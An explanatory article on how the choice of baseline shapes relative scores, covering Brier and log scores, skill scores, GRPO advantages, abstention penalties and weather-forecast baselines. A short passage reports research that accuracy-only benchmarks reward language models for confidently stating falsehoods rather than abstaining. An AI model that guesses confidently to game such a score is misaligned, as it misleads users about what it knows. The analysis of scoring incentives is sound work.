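# How the choice of baseline shapes what relative scoring rewards

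## What a relative score is made of

A relative score measures a performance by comparing it with another on the same task. For example, a weather service reports how much smaller its temperature errors are than those of a forecast that always gives the seasonal average. A company training a language model compares each answer with the average of the model's other answers to the same question. A research group announces that a new method reaches an old result in half the time.

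Relative scores all have the same parts. The agent is whoever or whatever is being scored, such as a forecaster, a model or a research method. The raw score measures the agent's performance by itself. The baseline is the performance the agent is compared with, and a formula combines the raw score and the baseline into one number.

Someone has to choose the baseline. Meteorologists traditionally use a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, such as the average temperature for the date. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, calls this a standard forecast. A baseline can also be a crowd of experts, a rival model or last year's record, and the same work can look excellent beside one and mediocre beside another.

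### Raw scores for forecasts

Forecasting has simple and well-studied raw scores. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(f − o)²

and a forecaster's mean Brier score is the average of this over many questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, certainty in the wrong outcome earns 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the yes/no figure above. Both versions are still in use, and anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which one they have.

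The log score is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is at most 0, and here higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a forecasting website that builds its scores on this rule, gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. The move raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. In the second case, the same move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02.

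Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score. Many sensible-looking rules fail this test, including one that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72 under this rule, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer does best, with Metaculus' figures for the same die being −0.45 for the honest answer, −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

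For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting honestly, though some relative scores built on proper rules lose this property. The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecaster. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, and it remains in the expected score even when the forecaster knows the exact probability.

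### Difficulty, and how a baseline removes it

That leftover term is the main reason people use relative scores. A raw score mixes the agent's ability with the difficulty of the task, so a mediocre forecaster with easy questions can outscore a good one with hard questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe running into this problem on ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests language models on real future events. Raw Brier scores worked there until forecasters answered different sets of questions.

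Scoring forecasters on the same questions still leaves a problem, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate (how often events of that kind happen). A rare-event specialist answers every rare-event question perfectly and says 50% on all the coin tosses, for a mean Brier score of 0.125. A coin-toss specialist knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, for a mean of about 0.10. The coin-toss specialist gets the better raw score because the rare events had so little error to remove. Someone who cares more about rare events, such as a buyer of earthquake insurance, might well prefer the rare-event specialist.

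Raw scores are also hard to interpret. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) points out that the Brier score is measured in squared probabilities, so a figure such as 0.086 means nothing to most people. They can at least understand a relative result such as "better than the crowd".

The ideal baseline is a forecaster who knows the true probability. Subtracting that forecaster's expected score removes p(1 − p) exactly and leaves (f − p)², the part of the error due to the forecaster being scored. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) obtain this baseline by asking language models about simulated worlds. They freeze a simulated city, replay its future 1,000 times with different random seeds, and take the share of replays in which an event occurs as the event's true probability.

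Nobody can replay the real world, so every other baseline only approximates a question's difficulty. A common one is other people's error on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions and found that when the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the market's full score therefore overcorrects for difficulty and makes forecasters who happen to face hard questions look better than they are.

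### Three ways of combining the two

**Subtracting the baseline** from a raw score keeps the result in the same units. Metaculus' peer score, for example, subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters on a question from a forecaster's own log score, then multiplies the result by 100. If three people gave 80%, 60% and 40% to something that then happened, their peer scores would be about +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on any one question always add up to zero.

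**Dividing by the baseline.** The usual example in forecasting is the skill score,

1 − (agent's error ÷ baseline's error),

which is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the baseline, and it has no lower limit. If the seasonal average is off by 2 degrees and a forecaster's skill score is 25%, the forecaster has removed half a degree of error. Speedup is also a ratio, the baseline's time divided by the agent's time to the same result, so a method that needs 4 hours where the old one needed 10 has a speedup of 2.5.

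Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that forecasters should mostly avoid comparing skill scores across tasks, even though ratios have no units. A skill score uses perfect foresight as its target, which nobody can reach when the outcome is partly chance. It is also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft shows that if two forecasting systems are equally accurate by construction, with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill score of one against the other is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts. This is −25% with 10 forecasts and about −2% with 100. The difference between their scores does not have this bias.

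Some relative scores record only whether the agent won, not by how much. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the agent's output to the baseline's. It is useful when outputs have no raw score, as with essays or chatbot replies. A rank depends only on how many rivals the agent beat. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares professional forecasters with AI systems by both score margin and rank. The team of ten professionals led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. On the individual leaderboard, however, professionals took the top four places, which gives little hint that the teams had practically tied.

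People often mix the three. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI forecasters, subtracts each question's average Brier score, divides by the score of a forecaster who rates all options equally likely, and also counts pairwise wins.

The choice among them can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose the base rate is the baseline on every question for the two specialists. Subtracting it takes the same amount off both scores, so the coin-toss specialist stays ahead. Computing a skill score separately for the rare events and the coin tosses, then averaging the two, puts the rare-event specialist ahead. The rare-event specialist gets 100% and 0%, averaging 50%, while the coin-toss specialist gets 0% and 40%, averaging 20%. A single skill score over all 100 questions puts the coin-toss specialist ahead again, 34% to 16%.

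The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested how well several of these scores recover ability, using simulated forecasters whose true skill it had set. Dominus quotes rank correlations with true skill of 0.64 for the raw Brier score, 0.78 for a skill score, 0.81 for the peer score, and 0.91 for the institute's own method, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Every relative score beat the raw one in this test, though simulated forecasters behave more regularly than real ones.

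### Reward and advantage

Reinforcement learning uses the same subtraction to train models. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a model uses to choose its actions or answers. A reward function scores each answer, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage is this reward minus a baseline. If the advantage is positive, the training step changes the policy to make that answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

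The baseline is an estimate of the expected reward. One approach, explained in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), trains a value function to predict how well the model will do from a given point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. *PanoEnv* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about panoramic images, uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. Other versions, such as the one in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), also divide each reward's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation.

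Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. On an easier problem that the model gets right seven times out of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of only +0.125. The raw reward for a correct answer is 1 in both cases, but before any division by the standard deviation, the correct answer to the harder problem counts six times as much. Subtracting the mean also makes the updates more stable, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Unlike a forecaster's relative score, which the forecaster can ignore, the advantage directly changes what the model will do next.

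### One forecaster, three baselines

Suppose a forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.08 on events that happen 10% of the time, and a crowd of other forecasters answering the same questions scores 0.075. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and always forecasting 10% would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Error removed | Skill score | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
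| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 68% | Yes |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 11% | Yes |
| The crowd | 0.075 | −0.005 | −7% | No |

The forecaster is the same in every row, and all three skill scores are correct. Most of the 68%, the highest score, comes from knowing that the events are rare, since someone who knows only that and always says 10% already scores 64% against the 50% baseline. The 11% measures what the forecaster adds beyond the base rate. The −7% is the figure that matters to someone who could have used the crowd's forecast instead.

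Real results move around in the same way. In the simulated city of Lee and colleagues, 23 of 24 language models beat a constant forecast of 50% on questions of middling probability, and 17 beat the base rate. In autumn 2025 Bastani and colleagues put superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, at 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best language model at 0.101. They described the gap both as a Brier score 25% worse and as 60% of the possible improvement over always saying 50%, against the superforecasters' 68%. (That gap has since closed or nearly so: the institute announced probable parity in July 2026, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recounts.)

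A baseline can also change after the forecasts are made. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. Between April and August 2026, their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on a 100-point scale. Dominus traced the drop to the scale, which includes the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions. That average had risen by 36.9%, while the superforecasters' margin over the market on their own questions had stayed the same.

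## Checking whether a baseline changes the best strategy

Changing the baseline moved that forecaster's skill score from 68% to −7% without any change in the forecasts. A baseline does more harm when it changes which strategy scores best. Readers who know the baseline can discount a flattering score, but they can't recover the honest forecasts that someone distorted to get it, or the good model that a developer discarded because it scored badly.

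Four questions will usually show whether a baseline affects the best strategy:

1. Can the agent influence the baseline?
2. How does the baseline enter the score? The formula may subtract it, or it may multiply or divide by something that depends on the outcome.
3. May the agent choose which tasks to attempt?
4. Does the reward depend on the score itself, or only on winning or rank?

A baseline changes only the reported score, not the best strategy, if the agent cannot influence it, the formula subtracts it, every task is compulsory, and the reward grows in proportion to the score. If any of these conditions fails, the best strategy may change, so there is reason to work it out before using the score.

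The easiest problem to see is that an agent may be able to influence the baseline. Lowering the baseline by one point benefits the agent as much as raising its own score by one point, and may be less work. Suppose for now that the agent can't influence the baseline.

### Subtracting the baseline

Let S(r, o) be the raw score for a report r when the outcome is o, with higher scores better, and let b(o) be the baseline's score for the same outcome. The agent's expected relative score is

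E[S(r, o) − b(o)] = E[S(r, o)] − E[b(o)].

The last term does not contain r, so the agent expects to lose the same amount to the baseline whatever it reports. The report that maximizes the raw score therefore also maximizes the relative score. For forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery state more generally that adding any function of the outcome alone to a proper scoring rule gives another proper scoring rule.

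The baseline b has to meet very few conditions. It can vary between questions, depend on luck, and be unknown to the agent. Even a baseline that subtracts 1,000 points if it rains and adds 50 if it stays dry gives a forecaster no reason to misstate the chance of rain.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance and is scored against a baseline forecast of 10%. Given that belief, the expected Brier score is 0.25 for the baseline and 0.21 for an honest report, an expected improvement of 0.04. The expected improvement is 0.09 against a baseline of 60% and zero against a baseline of 30%. The best report is 30% in all three cases.

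If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the baseline also keeps the ranking the same, as it did for the two specialists. Other changes to a score can preserve the best strategy but reorder the forecasters. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes scores that emphasize particular outcomes, notes that the true distribution gets the best average score under a proper rule with or without the weighting, but that weighting may reverse the order of two imperfect forecasts. So a change in ranking doesn't by itself show that the incentives are bad.

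### Dividing by the baseline

Now suppose that the formula multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports f expects

p·w₁·S(f, 1) + (1 − p)·w₀·S(f, 0).

Divide this by p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀, which does not depend on f. The result is the ordinary expected score of someone whose belief is

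q = p·w₁ ÷ (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

Since S is proper, the best report is q, which equals p only when the two weights are equal or the forecaster is certain. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the same result for forecasts of any quantity, where the best report is proportional to the weight times the forecaster's true belief.

A skill score on a single event has exactly this problem, because dividing by the baseline's error amounts to multiplying by a weight. Take the 10% baseline again. If the event happens, the baseline's squared error is 0.81, and if it doesn't, the error is 0.01. The forecaster's own error therefore counts 81 times as much when the event fails to happen. With a belief of 30%, the expected skill score is

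1 − [0.3(1 − f)² ÷ 0.81 + 0.7f² ÷ 0.01].

The best report is about 0.5%, with an expected skill of +0.63, while the honest report of 30% has an expected skill of −5.48. The honest report scores +0.40 when the event happens, which is 30% of the time. It scores −8 the other 70% of the time, because its squared error of 0.09 is then nine times the baseline's 0.01.

For this score, the best report's odds are the honest odds multiplied by the square of the baseline's odds. A baseline of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so it divides the forecaster's odds by 81, and a forecaster who is 90% sure of the event does best to report only 10%. A baseline of 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which turns an honest 30% into a report of 97%. A baseline of 50% doesn't change the best report, because its error is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

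Note that the baseline *forecast* in this example was fixed in advance, and that did not help. What has to be fixed is the denominator. If the scorer announces the constant 10% forecast's long-run Brier score of 0.09 as the denominator and uses it whatever happens, the two weights are equal and honesty is best again. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, draw the line in the same place. A Brier skill score stays proper if its base rate comes from other data, which makes the denominator a constant, but not if the base rate comes from the events being scored. (Over many events the advantage of misreporting fades, as Murphy showed in 1973.)

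The expected scores of three possible reports, for a forecaster who believes 30%, are:

| Report | Baseline's error minus forecaster's | Skill score, dividing by the baseline's error on this event | Skill score, dividing by 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.05 | **+0.63** | −2.30 |
| 10% (copying the baseline) | 0 | 0 | −1.78 |
| 30% (honest) | **+0.04** | −5.48 | **−1.33** |

Even the best available report has a negative score in the last column, because the forecaster thinks this event is much less predictable than the events behind the 0.09, and a fixed denominator doesn't adjust for that. The reports are still in the right order. A more presentable score is the baseline's actual error minus the report's error, divided by 0.09, which gives the honest report +0.44 and copying the baseline 0.

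A fixed denominator can still change which questions a forecaster gains most by working on. Suppose the scorer divides by the base rate's expected error on each kind of question, which is 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance and 0.25 for coin tosses. Removing 0.01 of error then raises skill by 21 percentage points on a rare event and 4 on a coin toss. A forecaster with limited time should report honestly on both kinds of question but work mostly on the rare events. The scorer may want this, but dividing every score by the same constant would avoid it.

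The baseline's effect on the best strategy matters even if the agents don't know how the scoring works or aren't trying to game it. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone wants to influence the forecaster. If the event in the 30% example really has a 30% chance of happening, a model that forecasts 30% will usually get a lower single-event skill score than one that forecasts 0.5% for every event of that kind. A developer who picks the model with the higher average will then pick the second one.

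Weights can also enter through the choice of which results to count. Scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes gives those cases a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the mean of the distribution each outcome was drawn from, with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. Counting only the events that a baseline failed to predict would risk the same problem, because it also selects cases by their outcomes.

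A scorer can soundly emphasize extremes by asking for the probability that the outcome will exceed each of a range of high thresholds, and scoring those probabilities every time, including when nothing extreme happens. In the same simulation, the ideal forecaster again did far better than the extremist under a score of this kind, with a mean penalty of 0.018 compared with 0.575.

### When tasks are optional

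On a compulsory task, relative scoring subtracts the baseline whatever the agent does, so the baseline cancels when strategies are compared. If the agent may skip the task and receive zero, scoring subtracts the baseline only if the agent attempts it. Attempting the task then has an expected relative score of E[S] − b, so the agent should attempt it only if the expected raw score, E[S], exceeds the baseline, b. The baseline still doesn't affect the best way to do the task once the agent has decided to attempt it.

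In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on factual questions with a fixed deduction, τ, for answering. The model received 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for replying that it didn't know. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − τ on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above τ. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when τ is 0.65 and abstain when τ is 0.85.

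Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why language models keep confidently stating falsehoods. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Plain accuracy slightly favored o4-mini, but GPT-5-mini scored higher once the questions stated a penalty for errors.

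Kalai and colleagues describe two ways to score abstentions and wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 in both. In the first version, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. In the second, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t at 0.75, an abstention earns 0.75 in the first version and an error loses 3 in the second. Subtracting t from every score in the first version and dividing by 1 − t gives the second, so in both it is worth answering only above 75% confidence. The reported scores still differ. A model that answers everything and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 in the first version and 0.20 in the second, while one that always abstains scores 0.75 and 0.

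Subtracting t doesn't change the best strategy because it applies to abstentions as well. Subtracting t only when the model answers would lower the reward for answering relative to abstaining.

Averaging can also raise the score an agent must expect before a task is worth attempting. Suppose an agent has averaged 0.10 above the baseline on the tasks it has attempted so far, and expects to beat the baseline by 0.04 on the next one. Attempting it would raise the agent's total relative score but lower its average over attempted tasks, so the agent should attempt it if the scorer uses the total and skip it if the scorer uses that average. Under averaging, the threshold is the baseline plus the agent's own average margin, which gives good agents a reason to turn down tasks they would do well.

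A model may still not respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts like those of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely reacted to the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be correct. Someone who saw only the 91% rate might conclude that the models were responding to the threshold, when nearly all of the effect came from the prompt's wording.

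Terven and colleagues also had trouble changing a model's behavior through training, and none of the changes they tried in their reinforcement learning runs gave consistent gains. They did better when they left the answering model alone, trained a separate model to estimate whether each answer was correct, and released only answers whose estimate exceeded τ. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own calibrated confidence, this raised the share of questions answered on one dataset from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, however, the method scored below a model that always abstains. The threshold τ is useful for deciding when to answer only if someone can estimate the model's chance of being right, and an estimator tuned on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

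### When only winning counts

Suppose policy A always scores 6, and policy B scores 10 or 0 with equal chance. A has the better average, 6 against 5. Now pay each of them only for beating a baseline:

| Baseline | A wins | B wins | A's average margin | B's average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0% | 50% | −2 | −3 |

By margin, A is one point ahead against either baseline, as the subtraction result requires. By wins, A is far ahead against the weak baseline but has no chance against the strong one. Counting wins therefore favors risk when the baseline is strong and safety when it is weak. The better strategy changes at a baseline of 6, the score A reliably gets. Like a strong baseline, a contest for first place favors risk, because an entrant has to beat the best of the others.

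Investors face the same incentive. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes the strategy that maximizes the probability of beating a fixed target as essentially all-or-nothing. The investor gets no credit for a near miss or for money above the target, so the best strategy is to spend the whole budget on reaching the target exactly in as many situations as possible.

Rewarding only whether a forecast beats the baseline can also distort forecasts. Suppose the earlier forecaster, who believes the event is 30% likely, is rewarded only for getting a lower Brier score than the 10% baseline on that one event. Any report below 10% beats the baseline if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks is 70% likely. The honest report of 30% beats it only if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks is 30% likely. The forecaster's best strategy is therefore to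 report any number below 10%, and 9% is as good as 0%.

Real baselines usually vary, and how they vary determines how much an agent gains from taking risks. Let F(x) be the probability that the baseline scores below x. If the baseline's score is independent of the agent's, and ties are too rare to matter, an agent whose score is X wins with probability E[F(X)]. A win rate therefore rewards a score of x with F(x) on average, so choosing the baseline amounts to choosing the agent's attitude to risk. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) shows conversely that the expected utility of a gamble, the standard measure of how much a person values it, can be read as the probability that it beats another, independent gamble.

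If the baseline is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%. These win rates are exactly proportional to their average scores, so the distortion is gone. If the baseline scores 5 half the time and 8 the other half, A and B tie at 50%. Anyone who has to use win rates can therefore reduce the distortion by comparing agents against baselines with a wide spread of scores instead of just one baseline.

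The independence condition matters even when an agent cannot influence its baseline, because being able to predict the baseline is enough to violate the condition. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2005), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the agent's result and the benchmark are independent. Without independence, two results can have identical distributions and one can still beat the other as often as desired, as De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013) show in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence*. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely situations, and the baseline scores 1 in the first, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10. The agent scores one point more than the baseline in the first nine situations and only 1 in the last. Both produce each score from 1 to 10 equally often, yet the agent wins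 90% of the time. Its average margin is zero, because it gains one point nine times and loses nine points once.

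## Choosing a fixed baseline for forecasters

A fixed baseline follows a rule that forecasters cannot influence, such as "always say 50%" or "repeat yesterday's value". The choice of rule still determines which forecasts count as having no skill, and therefore which forecasters and questions look good. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide for meteorologists, lists three usual choices: random chance, the long-run record (climatology) and the latest observation (persistence). Scorers can also combine climatology and persistence or build a simple statistical model. Forecasters need different knowledge to beat each of these baselines.

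### Equal chances for every outcome

The simplest baseline gives every outcome the same probability, which is 50% on a yes/no question and 1/N on a question with N options. It needs no data, and anyone who knows anything about the question can beat it.

Metaculus uses this baseline for its Baseline score, a rescaled log score. On yes/no questions the published values fit the formula

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

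where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 either way, and certainty in the right outcome earns +100. Like the log score, the Baseline score is proper on any one question.

The trouble starts when forecasters choose their questions. Even forecasters who know the exact probabilities expect very different scores from different questions:

| True probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
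|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +71 |

Suppose everyone knows that one event is 95% likely, and most people think another is a coin flip. A forecaster who predicts 95% for the first event expects a score of +71, while an expert who works out that the second is really 80% likely expects only +28. The average score on Metaculus' yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023, less than a fifth of the expected score on the easy question.

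Forecasters with limited time therefore have an incentive to answer questions with a near-certain answer first, and to skip questions near 50% if the leaderboard averages scores. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions removes this incentive. A baseline of 95% on the first question also removes it, because forecasting 95% then earns nothing.

### The long-run frequency

Climatology uses the past frequency of an event as its forecast. Forecasters can beat it only by telling apart cases that it gives the same probability.

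The choice of baseline matters for AI forecasters because benchmarks often mix questions with very different base rates. In the mixed set from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the rare-event specialist had a Brier score of 0.125 and the coin-toss specialist about 0.1. Against an even-odds baseline, their skill scores are 50% and about 60%. Forecasting the base rate for each type of question would score 40%, so most of either specialist's score can be achieved without insight into individual questions.

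The same paper describes 100 questions of the form "Will Cardinal X become pope?" One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is clearly more useful, but with a baseline of 50% on every question, the two skill scores are 96% and 97%. With the 1% base rate as the baseline, they are 0% and 14%.

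The scorer also has to decide where the frequency comes from. Outside data can keep the skill score proper, but Jolliffe and Stephenson note that scorers usually take the frequency from the events they are scoring. This gives forecasters an incentive to hedge, which means reporting something other than what they believe.

How much hedging this encourages depends on the number of forecasts. In 1973, Murphy compared a skill score for each individual forecast with one for a whole collection. Both are improper. The individual score can encourage a great deal of hedging, but the collective score generally encourages only a little, and with about 100 forecasts or more it is close to strictly proper.

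Adding up the errors over several independent events before dividing quickly weakens the incentive to misreport. The earlier forecaster, who believed 30%, did best to report 0.5% against a 10% baseline on a single event. With 10 such events, the best report rises to 15%, and with 100 it rises to 29%. One outcome hardly changes the baseline's total error over 100 events, so the denominator is nearly constant. Scorers who want a skill score should therefore divide totals rather than average skill scores from single events.

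### Pooling places with different base rates

Dividing totals causes a different problem if the events have different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate it with two imaginary islands where the weather is unpredictable. Each day's temperature is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on the first island and −α on the second. The forecasts are drawn at random from the same island's distribution, independently of that day's weather, and the event is a temperature above zero.

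Nobody on this planet has any forecasting skill, so a sensible score should be zero. For α = 1, however, the usual calculation goes as follows:

1. The event happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second.
2. Forecasting the local frequency every day gives an expected Brier score of 0.133 on either island.
3. Over both islands together, the event happens half the time, so the pooled baseline says 50% every day and scores 0.25.
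4. The skill score is 1 − 0.133/0.25, or 47%.

All of that 47% comes from knowing which island is warmer. With α = 2 the score is 91%, and it approaches 100% as the difference between the islands grows. This also makes real progress look small. At α = 2, a forecaster who removed half of the remaining error would move only from 91% to 96%.

Pooling also gives some places more weight than others, even if each has its own baseline. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras consider a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of heavy rain at two places, both of which then stay dry. The base rate is 5% at the first place and 25% at the second, so the skill scores are 0% and 96%, which average 48%. Adding up the errors from both places before calculating the skill score gives 92%, because the second place accounts for almost all of the baseline's error.

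Real rainfall forecasts show a similar effect. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States over 25 winters. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect yes/no forecasts and 0 for random ones. They got 0.415 when they pooled the whole country into one table of hits and misses. They got about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results.

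They suggest several remedies:

- **Give each place its own base rate.** This brings the islands' score back to zero but leaves the uneven weighting.
- **Score each group separately, then average.** This fixes both problems but needs plenty of data in every group. With only ten events, a frequency calculated from those same events has an expected error 10% lower than that of a forecaster who knows the true probability, so good forecasters look unskilled.
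- **Redefine the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere.** For example, forecasters can predict whether a day will be warmer than the local median. This may not answer the user's question, which could be whether the temperature will fall below freezing.

The AI Weather Quest, a forecasting contest run by the European weather centre ECMWF, takes the third approach. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes how teams forecast temperature, rainfall and air pressure three and four weeks ahead, giving a probability for each fifth of the climatological distribution. Each fifth has a base rate of 20% everywhere, so a model gets no credit for predicting less rain in deserts than elsewhere.

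Hamill and Juras also recommend testing any skill score by running the base-rate forecast itself through the same calculation. If the result isn't zero, the score includes credit for the base rates.

### The last observed value, and mixtures

Persistence forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one, so forecasters beat it by predicting changes. It can be much harder or much easier to beat than climatology.

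No single baseline marks zero skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a strictly proper score that averages over separate forecasts can't give all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. If always saying 10% and always saying 50% scored equally well on an event with a 10% chance, a forecaster who believed 10% would have no reason to say 10% rather than 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best of the unskilled forecasts.

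In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) reports general agreement on this principle and surprise at how little it had affected practice. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when climatology beats persistence, and that a mixture of the two beats both.

For a series with a stable mean and variance σ², the answer depends on r, the correlation between the latest value and the one to forecast. The mean squared errors are

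- climatology: σ²
- persistence: 2(1 − r)σ²
- best mixture: (1 − r²)σ².

The best mixture starts from the long-run average and adds r times the latest value's departure from it. In units of σ², the errors are:

| Correlation r | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Persistence is the harder baseline to beat when r is above 0.5, and climatology is harder when r is below 0.5. The mixture is always at least as hard to beat as either. It matters most around r = 0.5, where a forecaster who simply submitted the mixture as their forecast could report 25% skill against both simple baselines. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if scorers adopted the mixture as their baseline.

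A study of drought forecasts in Bangladesh shows how much the choice can matter for machine learning. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, trained five models to predict a drought index that adds up the balance of rainfall and evaporation over 3, 6 or 12 months. Consecutive values of the 12-month index share 11 months of data, so last month's value is already a good forecast. These are the results one month ahead, with the average over the test period standing in for climatology:

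| Index | Correlation r | Persistence's skill against the average | Best model's skill against the average | Best model's skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | 0.64 | 0.315 | 0.595 | 0.408 |
| 6-month | 0.80 | 0.565 | 0.717 | 0.350 |
| 12-month | 0.93 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.148 |

The 12-month forecasts look best and the 3-month forecasts worst when scored against the average, but the order reverses when they are scored against persistence. At 12 months, two of the five models were less accurate than persistence, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin. The formula for the best mixture suggests that using this mixture as the baseline would lower the last column further, to roughly 0.31, 0.21 and 0.05, if the test years behaved like the full record.

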